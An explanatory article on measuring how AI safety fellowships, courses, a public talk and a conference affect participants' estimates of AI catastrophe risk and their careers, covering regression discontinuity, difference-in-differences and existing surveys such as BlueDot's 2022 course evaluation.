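# Baseline surveys of applicants to AI safety fellowships and introductory courses

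## Selection, programme effects and the admission cutoff

Several organisations run fellowships and courses for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Graduates of these programmes tend to think an AI catastrophe is likely, and a baseline survey of applicants can help show how much of that view they already held. The programme asks all applicants what they believe before it announces its decisions, then asks both admitted and rejected applicants the same questions months or years later. The answer of most interest is the catastrophe estimate, often written as p(doom), which is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster.

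Even specialists disagree widely about P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part.

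Field asked participants how well they knew four ideas from the AI safety literature and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Those who knew the ideas least tended to be the least worried. Among participants with little knowledge of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their main goal, were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. That correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity hardly predicted whether participants agreed that technical AI researchers should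 be concerned about catastrophic risks, as 77% of the sample did. Field measured agreement on a five-point scale throughout, so the results show attitudes and not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

The pattern could come from learning or from selection, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who find the worry silly. Field leans towards learning, suggesting that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The sample's AI safety researchers, about ten people, were by far the least inclined to call the risks overstated, with an average agreement of 1.57 out of 5 against 3.27 for academics. But the two effects are mixed in this group, because most of its members came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, the AI safety programme at which Field did the research. They had chosen to apply, and they had presumably read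 a good deal about AI risk by then.

In one part of the survey, Field tested learning directly by randomly assigning each participant one short text and comparing their answers before and after reading it. The text was either one of three warnings about AI or technology in general or, as a control, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading differs too much from weeks of study for this result to show much about the effect of a whole programme. The response rate was also only about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Sceptics who knew the literature well but had tired of the subject had little reason to respond, and their absence would make knowledge and worry look more closely linked than they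 are.

### The programmes

MATS selects applicants in several stages for a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Fellows work under mentors from organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

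AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which teams spend about three months on a project. The organisers choose the project leads, and each lead then reads applications and picks a team. The organisers describe the camp as mainly a way of learning by doing, and they recruit many newcomers to the field.

BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit, offers free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Most take 25 to 30 hours, split between reading and facilitated discussion in groups of about eight. By late 2026 it had trained 12,000 people, far more than the other two, and it asks much less of each participant.

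### Three parts of one gap

Suppose a researcher surveys the alumni of a fellowship and finds them far more worried than the public. Invented figures show what the gap can contain. The public puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average and stays there. Applicants to the fellowship put it at 20% when they apply. The applicants whom the fellowship goes on to admit put it at 26% when they apply and at 36% a year later. The gap between alumni and public is then 26 points, and it divides like this:

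36 − 10 = (20 − 10) + (26 − 20) + (36 − 26) = 10 + 6 + 10

Of the 26 points, 10 come from self-selection, because people who apply already differ from people who don't. Another 6 come from admission, because the fellowship picks applicants who are more worried than the rest of the pool. Selection, meaning every difference in belief that exists before the programme starts, therefore accounts for 16 points, and the remaining 10 are later change. A survey of alumni alone cannot separate selection from later change.

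Self-selection is visible in how programmes recruit. BlueDot Impact's page for *AGI Strategy*, the course where most of its students begin, is written for readers who have followed the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concluded that "the people building AGI" have no "serious plan for making it go well". People who think the subject is overblown will probably not apply.

Admission can raise a cohort's average concern about AI risk even if nobody asks applicants about their beliefs. If the correlation Field found between knowledge of AI safety and concern holds among applicants, reviewers who reward that knowledge will admit a slightly more worried group than they reject. Some criteria favour worried applicants more directly. AI Safety Camp judges prospective project leads partly on how their project would make the world safer, and someone who sees no danger will struggle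 to answer convincingly. MATS accepts applicants with no AI safety experience, which may weaken the effect. Measuring the effect of admission in any programme requires a survey of the whole applicant pool.

In this example, the fellowship could have caused at most the 10 points of later change, assuming that its members would not have become less worried on their own. It may have caused much less, because their views can also change without it. Applicants have just spent days or weeks explaining why they want to work on AI risk, and they go on reading, talking to like-minded friends and following the news whether or not the fellowship takes them. Comparing them with the public, whose level of worry did not change that year, would attribute all 10 points to the fellowship.

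### Adding the cutoff

Rejected applicants make a better comparison group, though the average rejected applicant will not do, since reviewers had reasons for preferring others. The useful ones are the near-miss applicants, whose admission scores (the numbers or ranks by which a programme orders its applicants) fall just below the cutoff at which the chance of admission jumps. Continuing with invented figures:

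| | On applying | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just admitted | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Just rejected | 24% | 30% | +6 |
| Difference | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The programme effect is the difference between a person's later estimate and the one they would have held if they had not been admitted. Applicants just below the cutoff show roughly what those just above it would have believed without the fellowship. The rejected applicants' estimates moved by 6 points, so we can attribute only the other 4 points of the raw 10-point change to the programme.

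Statisticians call this kind of comparison regression discontinuity. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study whether merit awards changed students' later academic careers (Lee and Lemieux 2009, *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*). A test score decided who got an award, so they compared students just above the pass mark with those just below it.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give the formal definition. Let X be the admission score, c the cutoff and Y the outcome, here the later catastrophe estimate. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if admitted and Y(0) if rejected, and a researcher only ever sees one of them. The effect at the cutoff is

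$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = c] = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

The two limits are the values that the average outcome approaches as scores near the cutoff from above and from below. In the table they are 35% and 30%, a difference of 5 percentage points. If Y is the change since applying, they are 10 and 6, a difference of 4.

The second equality assumes that the averages of Y(0) and Y(1) both vary smoothly with the score at c, so that without the admission decision there would be no jump there. There must also be applicants with scores close to the cutoff. Lee and Lemieux explain that smoothness is often believable because applicants can raise their chances by preparing well but cannot control their exact score, which may depend on which reviewer read the file. Among people who end up near the cutoff, whether they fall above or below it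 is then close to random.

Hardly any applicants score exactly at the cutoff, so the estimate has to include people some way from it, and the shape of the relationship between score and belief then matters. Suppose later catastrophe estimates rise by half a point for every extra point of admission score, with or without the programme. Applicants within ten points above the cutoff will score about 10 points higher on average than those within ten points below, so their catastrophe estimates will be about 5 points higher even if the fellowship had no effect. The usual remedy is to fit a separate line on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Lee and Lemieux advise trying several plausible shapes and band widths and trusting the results that hold across them.

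### Checking the assumption

No one can test the smoothness assumption itself, since it concerns outcomes that nobody sees. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe several indirect checks.

A researcher can check for manipulated scores by counting applicants on each side of the cutoff. If many scores bunch just above it and few fall just below, someone has probably raised some applicants' scores to get them admitted. In fellowship admissions, this is more likely to be a reviewer who likes a candidate than the applicant, who seldom knows where the cutoff will fall. If reviewers do this more readily for candidates who share their worries, the just-admitted will differ from the just-rejected in the belief under study. An even count does not rule out manipulation, however, since reviewers could move equal numbers in both directions.

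Another check is to look for jumps at the cutoff in anything the programme cannot have affected. Age, education and baseline answers should be about equal on both sides. Later outcomes can serve too, if the programme could not have influenced them. Cattaneo and Titiunik give the example of a study of Head Start, an American social programme for young children. In 1965 the government helped the 300 poorest counties write their funding applications, and Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties on either side of that cutoff. They found no jump in deaths from causes that Head Start could not have influenced. Similarly, an AI safety fellowship might ask applicants for the probability of some disaster unrelated to AI, though the fellowship could easily change their views on that too.

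Finding no jump at the cutoff is weak evidence that the groups on either side are similar when few applicants are near it, because a small sample can fail to reveal a large difference. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that it may be better to presume that the groups differ and reject that presumption only if the data contradict it.

The method also requires a score, a cutoff and a rule linking them, all in place before the analysis. AI safety programmes often have many cutoffs that each apply to a small group, since AI Safety Camp's project leads each pick their own team and MATS applicants apply to particular mentors' research streams. Researchers commonly handle this by measuring each applicant's distance from the cutoff that applied to them and pooling the results. Coarse scores are also a problem. If reviewers give whole marks out of ten, no score is arbitrarily close to the cutoff, and the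 researcher must either extrapolate from the nearest mark or assume that chance alone separated the people within a narrow band. If a project lead chose by overall impression and never wrote down a ranking, there is no cutoff to study.

### When admission and participation differ

Some admitted applicants decline their place, and some rejected ones get in the following year or take a similar course elsewhere. This is crossover, and it shrinks the contrast at the cutoff. Researchers then use the "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in participation. With D equal to 1 for people who took the programme and 0 for everyone else,

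$$\tau_{F} = \frac{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]}{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[D \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[D \mid X = x]}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 85% of just-admitted applicants take part and 25% of just-rejected applicants end up in the same or an equivalent programme. Admission then raises participation by 60 percentage points, so the 4-point effect of being admitted implies an effect of 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7 points, for taking part. This estimate applies only to people whose participation depended on the decision, known as compliers, and not to applicants who would have joined such a programme anyway.

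The division is valid only under two further conditions. Admission must not discourage anyone from taking part, which seems a safe assumption. It must also affect beliefs only through participation, which is a less safe assumption here. A rejected applicant may become discouraged, take a job in another industry and stop thinking about AI risk, in which case the rejection has lowered their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The fuzzy calculation would count that drop as an effect of taking the fellowship. The plain comparison at the cutoff avoids this problem because it measures the effect of the admission decision, including any effect of being rejected. It is also the figure that matters to a programme deciding whether to offer one more place.

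### Beyond the cutoff

The regression discontinuity estimate applies only to applicants at the admission cutoff. In the notation of *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), μ₁(x) is the average outcome that people with score x would have if admitted, and μ₀(x) is the average if rejected. Researchers observe only μ₁ above the cutoff and only μ₀ below it. The cutoff, where these two ranges meet, is the only score at which they can estimate both averages and therefore the difference between them.

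A fellowship's strongest applicants have no rejected counterparts to compare them with. The programme may change them less than marginal fellows if they read the arguments years ago and have little left to change their minds about, or more if they get the most persuasive mentors. The 4-point effect estimated at the cutoff therefore accounts for 4 of the 26 points between alumni and the public only if the programme has the same average effect on all its fellows as on the marginal ones. In *Wanna Get Away?*, Angrist and Rokkanen studied the same problem at selective American schools that admit pupils by examination. They estimated effects for applicants well above the cutoff by using predictors of the outcome other than the admission score, and they point out that this requires stronger assumptions than the comparison at the cutoff.

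An estimate for applicants near the cutoff is enough for some decisions. A funder considering paying for ten more places, for example, wants to know about the near-miss applicants who would fill them. People well above the cutoff matter more for explaining why AI safety researchers as a group are so worried, and they usually outnumber those near it.

### What the baseline adds

A programme could compare applicants on either side of the admission cutoff without a baseline survey. It would write to both groups a year after the decision and, if it found outcome rates of 35% and 30%, report an effect of 5 percentage points. That estimate would be sound if chance decided which side of the cutoff each applicant fell on.

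Baseline answers let the programme check whether admission sorted applicants by belief. A large jump at the cutoff in the catastrophe estimates people gave on the day they applied would mean that it had. No other check bears as directly on the outcome. The 1-point gap in the table is small, but it is a fifth of the 5 points found later.

Subtracting it gives a difference-in-discontinuities estimate. In the model in *Geographic Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2021), the jump at the cutoff before the programme is γ, which stands for any stable sorting of people across the line. Afterwards the jump is γ + τ, where τ is the programme's effect. Subtracting the first from the second leaves τ, here 5 − 1 = 4. *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2024) states the condition for this to work: any later difference at the threshold that the treatment did not cause should have been there beforehand. The condition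 could fail if reviewers favoured people who were visibly becoming more involved, for instance by leaving a job to study AI safety. Such applicants might start level with the rest and pull ahead over the year even without the fellowship, and the subtraction would not remove that lead.

Baseline answers also make the estimate more precise, since much of the variation in later answers was already present at baseline. If beliefs are equally spread out at both times and the correlation between a person's two answers is ρ, the variance of the change is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the later answer alone, or 40% of it at ρ = 0.8. Below ρ = 0.5, subtracting the baseline adds noise, and it is better to include it as a control in the regression. Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that such controls improve precision but cannot make an invalid comparison valid without strong extra assumptions. They also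 report that researchers have used earlier measurements of an outcome to estimate effects away from the cutoff, so the baseline can help somewhat with applicants who have no rejected counterparts, though this requires more modelling.

The baseline survey contributes most outside the cutoff comparison. That comparison estimates only the programme effect, while measuring self-selection and admission requires surveying the whole pool at the start. Those measurements depend on candour, and an applicant who suspects that reviewers will see the answer may report more worry than they feel. If everyone in the example had overstated their worry by 5 points when applying and answered honestly a year later, the true split would be 5 points from self-selection, 6 from admission and 15 from later change, instead of 10, 6 and 10. The 4-point difference at the cutoff would stay the same, because the just-admitted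 and the just-rejected would have exaggerated equally.

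## Three surveys taken before and after a programme or event

Organisers close to the AI safety field have asked people the same questions before and after a summer fellowship, a public talk and a conference. None surveyed a whole pool of applicants before announcing who had got in, and only the organisers of the talk asked people to estimate the risk of catastrophe. But each survey ran into problems that a study of fellowship applicants would also face.

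### Summer fellows in 2022

In the summer of 2022, three organisations, SERI at Stanford, CHERI in Switzerland and CERI in Cambridge, paid a total of 78 early-career fellows to spend eight or ten weeks researching existential risks, threats to humanity's survival such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing SERI/CHERI/CERI summer program impact by surveying fellows* (L Rudolf L, 2022) reports the results of a joint survey. L Rudolf L had earlier helped design CERI's application process.

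Fellows filled in questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of the summer, so the "before" answers were recorded at the time rather than recalled later. They are not baseline answers in the sense used above, though, because the fellows already knew they had been accepted, and their first answers reflected anything they had read or decided since hearing the news. Rejected applicants were not surveyed.

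The main question asked fellows for the probability that they would "spend at least 5 years" of their lives in a job "closely related to x-risk mitigation". The average was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise. Fellows also ranked the greatest existential risks, which was the closest the survey came to a question about AI. AI dominated the rankings at the start and end of the summer, while climate change fell. A ranking would not show whether someone who already put AI first had raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 50%.

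Of the 78 fellows, 68 completed at least one questionnaire and 20 completed all three. To encourage candour, the organisers had each fellow make up an anonymous code from personal details and enter it every time. Some fellows failed to reproduce their codes, and in two cases a pair of fellows made up the same code. Fifty people completed the last questionnaire, but L Rudolf L could match only 25 of them to a first questionnaire, or about eight per programme. With so few, a single fellow who moved by 50 points would shift a programme's average by about 6 points.

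CHERI's fellows started about one standard deviation below the others and changed the most. The largest rise came from a CHERI fellow, but four others at CHERI became markedly less likely to expect such a career. CHERI had about 80 applicants for its 21 places, SERI about 325 for 33, and CERI more than 650 for 24. CHERI had also deliberately admitted some people who were less familiar with existential risk, because it thought the programme would make more difference to them. Nandini Shiralkar, one of CERI's organisers, thought CERI might have filtered harder for people who were already engaged. CERI later became ERA, whose AI fellowship was the setting for Field's survey. ERA openly assessed candidates on their "motivation to reduce existential risks" as well as their ability.

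Admission policy alone could produce the difference between the programmes. Suppose, with invented figures, that two fellowships teach in the same way, and each moves a fellow's answer a fifth of the way from its starting point to 100%. Fellows who begin at 90% finish at 92%, and fellows who begin at 40% finish at 52%. A fellowship that admits only people at 90% would record an average rise of 2 points, while one that admits equal numbers at 90% and 40% would record a rise of 7 points and look more than three times as effective. Even if the teaching has no effect, admission policy can affect how widely the changes vary, since newcomers to a subject tend to have less settled views and may answer differently from one month to the next. That would fit the mixture of rises and falls at CHERI.

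Fellows' answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the final questionnaire asked what had been most valuable, learning to do research came near the top, and fellows rated their gain in research skills slightly above what they would expect from an academic internship. But their ratings of how comfortable they would feel taking on a major research project barely changed over the summer. Their comfort with entrepreneurial projects, which the programmes did not teach, rose by more. Perhaps the fellows learned a good deal about research, including how hard it is, or perhaps they overstated their gains because they had enjoyed a paid summer.

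The last questionnaire came at the end of the programme, so the survey cannot show whether any effects lasted. It suggests that most fellows arrived with their career intentions largely formed. In 2023 ERA wrote that it was evaluating its impact in-house and might publish the results.

### A Harvard audience in March 2026

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026)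 reports the anonymous polls that the audience answered before and after the event.

The poll asked people how likely they thought it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. It told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably produces higher answers than a question that allows for government intervention. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range in their calculations.

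Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the first poll and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two, about half the audience. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which appears in the paper's summary as "50% to 70%". The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole range because enough people crossed the 60% line to put the middle respondent in the higher range. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Averaged over the 35 who changed, the net rise was about 16 points, or roughly one range.

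People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten, so it could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern is stronger, and is what one would expect if the arguments were new to some of the audience and familiar to others. It also supports the interpretation of the 2022 survey that a programme that admits newcomers will record more change. However, people rated their earlier familiarity only in the second poll, after an hour of discussion that may have changed how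 much they thought they had known.

Familiarity did not predict people's answers before the event, whereas in Field's sample those who knew least tended to be least worried. The likely reason is that someone who knows little about AI risk and still goes to an evening talk with that title is already unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, against 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The AI researchers who answered a similar probability question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. Their question lacked the clause about unimpeded companies and came more than two years earlier, but the 34-point gap between them and the audience before the event is much larger than the 6-point change after it. Self-selection probably accounts for much of that gap.

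Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, but this matters less over an hour than over a year because little else could have changed people's minds within the hour. Non-response is more of a concern. Forty people answered only the first poll, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave. If none of the forty had changed their answer, the mean rise among everyone who took the first poll would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

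The 6-point rise may also partly reflect a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. The speaker had co-written the book, had just spent an hour defending it and was one of the two people running the survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher risks and that anonymity only partly relieves it. They interpret the rise in people's confidence, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, as a sign that beliefs had changed. But a persuasive speaker can raise confidence whether or not the arguments are good, and people trying to please the speaker may well report more certainty too.

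Specialists can also be subject to demand effects. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, people at organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered two questions about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with median answers of 20% and 30%. When readers wondered why the figures were so high, the organiser suggested that some respondents might have been influenced by knowing that he thought the risk was high. A fellowship that surveys its own members faces a stronger version of this problem, because members may depend on it for funding, references and introductions. Rejected applicants have no such ties and may even feel some resentment. Comparing people on either side of the admission cutoff would not remove this bias, since it affects the two groups differently.

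The second poll came directly after the event, so it measured the audience's answers while the arguments were fresh. Kestin and Soares collected no personal details, so they cannot match a later answer to an earlier one. It is unknown whether the 29 people whose answers rose still gave higher answers a month later.

### Conference attendees and a comparison group

EAGx conferences are for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Local volunteers organise them with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which usually evaluates them by asking attendees what they gained, such as how many new connections they made. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, who were on the committee for the 2023 Australian conference in Melbourne, suspected that people who had enjoyed a conference would overstate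 its benefits. So in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) did not mention the conference in their questions. They asked attendees about their recent behaviour and current attitudes around the time of the conference and again about six months later, and put the same questions to people who had not gone.

They asked 21 questions. Some were about behaviour, such as how many effective altruism events people had attended in the past six months, how much they had donated, and when they had last read a relevant book or applied for a relevant job. Eight asked how much priority the movement should give to particular causes, including AI risk, on a scale from 0 (not a priority, or not familiar enough) to 4 (top priority). A respondent whose estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 5% to 30% could choose "top priority" both times.

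Fodor and Tidmarsh invited all roughly 300 successful applicants to take the survey in the weeks before the conference, and closed it the night before the conference opened. They recruited the comparison group through the conference mailing list, Facebook groups, personal invitations and emails to people who had been accepted but did not come.

| | First survey | Second survey | Share of those invited who finished |
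|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 65 | 38 | 14% |
| Comparison group | 69 | 40 | about 3% |

About 42% of each group did not complete the second survey, despite repeated reminders, a custom sticker and a donation of 50 Australian dollars to a charity of each respondent's choice. The similar dropout rates are reassuring, but different sorts of people may still have dropped out of each group.

### Difference-in-differences

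The two groups were unlike each other from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months against 3.1 for the comparison group, and knew 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask a favour, against 4.9. Comparing the groups only at the end would have credited the conference with gaps that already existed. Fodor and Tidmarsh therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the first and second answers, A for attendees and N for non-attendees, with a bar for a group's average:

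$$\hat{\tau}_{DD} = (\bar{Y}_{2,A} - \bar{Y}_{1,A}) - (\bar{Y}_{2,N} - \bar{Y}_{1,N})$$

The difference-in-discontinuities estimate described earlier makes the same subtraction, but only for people at an admission cutoff. Applied to whole groups, the method needs what economists call parallel trends. With Y(0) again standing for the outcome a person would have had without the programme, here the conference, the assumption is

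$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid A] = E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid N]$$

The two groups can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount if nobody had attended. No one can observe how the attendees would have changed without the conference, so the assumption depends on how similar the groups are in whatever causes change.

Comparing changes in two groups can give a misleading estimate if the time of year affects one group more than the other, as the donation results show. Attendees gave 43 dollars more in the second period than in the first, while the comparison group gave 1,263 dollars less. The estimated effect of the conference was therefore 43 − (−1,263) = 1,306 dollars, with a p-value of 0.004. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe this estimate, because many Australians who donate once a year do so near the end of the tax year in June, which fell within the six months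 covered by the first survey but not those covered by the second. The comparison group probably had more of these donors, since it probably contained more professionals and fewer students. Removing the three largest donors from that group reduced the estimate to 341 dollars, with a p-value of 0.09.

If a startling AI system comes out between two surveys of how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, those who follow the field closely may raise their estimates more than those who don't. Comparing fellows with casual readers would then make the fellowship look more influential than it was.

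### A null result and its critics

On every other question, both groups changed very little and by about the same amount. Fodor and Tidmarsh concluded that attitudes and behaviour in the movement are highly stable, and that for most measures they could rule out effects larger than about 20%. They pointed out that their questions had detected the initial differences between the groups, and so could pick up real differences.

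That argument is weaker than it looks, because the initial differences were large and any effect of a weekend conference is likely to be small. A calculation in the discussion of the study, made with a tool built by Willem Sleegers, put the chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on the attitude and behaviour scales at 22.8%. Such a difference could mean that a fifth of respondents had moved up one point. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 200 people in each group.

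Another critic argued that the design could hardly have detected an effect. For someone who attends a conference every year, this year's first answer already includes the effect of last year's conference, and the questionnaire did not separate newcomers from regulars. Fodor and Tidmarsh's side replied that a conference with a large effect should still leave people more active in the six months after it than in the six months before. The critic answered that this comparison would not show an effect spread evenly over the year. The critic seems right about this, but the objection is weaker for a fellowship, which most people do only once.

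The most serious difficulty is regression to the mean. Any single answer combines a person's usual view with the mood of the day or month, so people picked out for an extreme answer will on average give a less extreme one next time. If answers are equally spread out at both times and the correlation between them is ρ, then people who first answer y₁ in a population with mean μ will on average answer

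$$E[Y_2 \mid Y_1 = y_1] = \mu + \rho\,(y_1 - \mu)$$

Suppose applicants' average catastrophe estimate is 20% and ρ is 0.8. Those who first say 50% will average 44% the next time, even if nothing happens to them in between. If a fellowship admitted them and raised their estimates by 6 points, its surveys would show no change.

The bias in the conference study could run in either direction. If people sign up for a conference when their enthusiasm is at its peak, attendees would have become less enthusiastic without it, and a stable average could conceal a real effect. Tidmarsh and Fodor considered this the biggest weakness in the analysis when a reader questioned them about parallel trends. Their written study describes a possible bias in the opposite direction. Only about 5% of those invited answered the first survey, so the comparison group may have been people who were unusually keen at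 the time. Their enthusiasm would then have fallen further than that of attendees, making the conference look better than it was. Several surveys a year would help settle this by showing how much people's answers fluctuate when there is no conference.

### Comparison groups that people do not choose

Fodor and Tidmarsh did not use the conference's admissions process to form their comparison group. Most people in that group had simply not attended, and their reasons are probably related to the outcome. Fodor and Tidmarsh recommended that larger conferences take about sixty applicants on the borderline of acceptance and admit half of them at random. Random admission would address both parallel trends and regression to the mean, because only chance would separate the groups. With only thirty people in each group, fewer than the Australian study had, the estimate would be unbiased but very imprecise.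 It would also apply only to marginal applicants, like a regression discontinuity estimate.

De Leon and McQuillin (2016), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the cancellation of the American Political Science Association's 2012 meeting because of Hurricane Isaac, which did not depend on how keen scholars were to attend. They ran difference-in-differences regressions on about 31,000 articles and estimated that presentation at the conference brought an article 15 to 17 more downloads within two years.

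Impact Academy, a training organisation, followed up with some of the people it had rejected from Future Academy, a six-month programme on high-impact careers that began in October 2022 and drew about 400 applicants. According to its *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, staff wrote to the top 30 rejected applicants who were not already heavily involved in effective altruism and offered each a 20-dollar gift card. Fourteen (47%) replied, compared with at least 85% of the fellows. Staff then scored the expected career contribution of people in both groups, and the rejected applicants scored about 40% lower.

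That gap cannot be read as the programme's effect. The staff knew who had been a fellow when they gave the scores, and acknowledged being "obviously biased". They multiplied the total for the 14 rejected applicants who answered the email by 1.5 to match the 21 fellows, which assumes that those who did not answer were doing equally well. They also scored the fellows at the start but not the rejected applicants, so nobody knows how much of the gap already existed at the time of the decision. The questions were about careers and did not include an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

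Of the three surveys, only Fodor and Tidmarsh's followed up late enough to detect lasting change. Its results make a large, lasting shift in the average attendee's priorities unlikely, at least among the 14% who answered both times. The survey could have missed a modest shift. It could also have missed dramatic changes in a few people, which the conference organisers expect to account for most of the event's value.

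## What BlueDot and AI Safety Camp have measured

BlueDot and AI Safety Camp have both tried to work out how many people they brought into AI safety. Both counted careers, which anyone can look up on LinkedIn years later. But an applicant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe can't be recovered later unless someone asks for it when they apply.

### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

In early 2022 the future founders of BlueDot Impact ran an online course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. Two years later BlueDot counted how many of the 342 worked in AI safety.

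| Group | People | BlueDot's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the field when accepted | 18 | Starting point |
| In the field by early 2024, no interest in such a career when applying | 20 | Most would not be there without the course |
| In the field by early 2024, tentative plans to enter it when applying | 85 | The course sped them up |
| Not in the field full-time by early 2024 | 219 | None |

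The starting figure of 18 comes from the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any AI safety experience and career plans. For the later count, staff searched alumni's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent a survey in January 2024. They found 123 people working roughly full-time in the field, or 36% of the 342. To divide up the 105 newcomers, they compared each person's January 2022 plans with what they had done since, and used the survey replies.

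BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so some of the 123 may barely have taken the course. The 105 is 123 minus 18, which assumes that all 18 stayed in the field. BlueDot first wrote that "most of" the 20 would otherwise be working on something else, but credited the course with all 20 in its conclusion.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what these people would have done without the course. Someone whose form showed no plans to work on AI safety in January 2022 might have developed them anyway over the next two years. ChatGPT came out that November, AI was soon in the news every week, and job openings in the field multiplied. People who had already applied for an alignment course were well placed to notice. The figure of 20 could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because applicants wanted a place and so had a reason to profess an interest in AI safety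 careers. Some of the 85 may have had no serious plans until they took the course.

BlueDot's figure of 85 is based on alumni's own accounts of how the course helped them find roles sooner. BlueDot did not estimate how much sooner or report the survey's response rate. People who have just found a job they like may give too much credit to a free course they enjoyed.

BlueDot could have used the 108 rejected applicants as a check. It had asked them for the same CVs and LinkedIn profiles, so staff could have looked them up in the same way without needing replies. BlueDot's figures imply that 85 (26%) of the 324 accepted people who were not yet in the field would have entered it sooner or later anyway. If the rejected applicants had been just like them, about 28 of the 108 would have entered too. Finding 50 in the field would have suggested that the course made little difference to who entered.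 Finding 5 would have been harder to interpret, because either the course could have been effective or the reviewers could have been good at spotting people likely to enter the field.

The course's cost-effectiveness also depends on this split. At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If only 5 of the 20 owed their careers to the course, the cost would be £30,000 for each of those 5.

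Asking applicants to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe would have helped to show which newcomers the course may have influenced. Someone with no career plans who already put the chance at 40% may have needed only a job advert to start working on the problem. Someone who put it at 1% and works on preventing a catastrophe two years later has probably changed their mind, and the course is a plausible cause. The estimates would also have shown whether reviewers had admitted the more worried applicants, and the January 2024 survey could have repeated the question.

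### A question about worry in 2021

In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group where BlueDot's courses began, taught an earlier round to 168 people. Afterwards, 83 of them filled in a feedback form that asked how their perception of the risk from future AI systems had changed. 42% said they were now more concerned, 49% reported no change, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure.

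About 35 people became more worried and about 4 became less worried. If none of the 85 people who skipped the form became more worried, the share who did would drop from 42% of respondents to about 21% of participants. The answers show only the direction of the change, not its size, and there was no comparison group.

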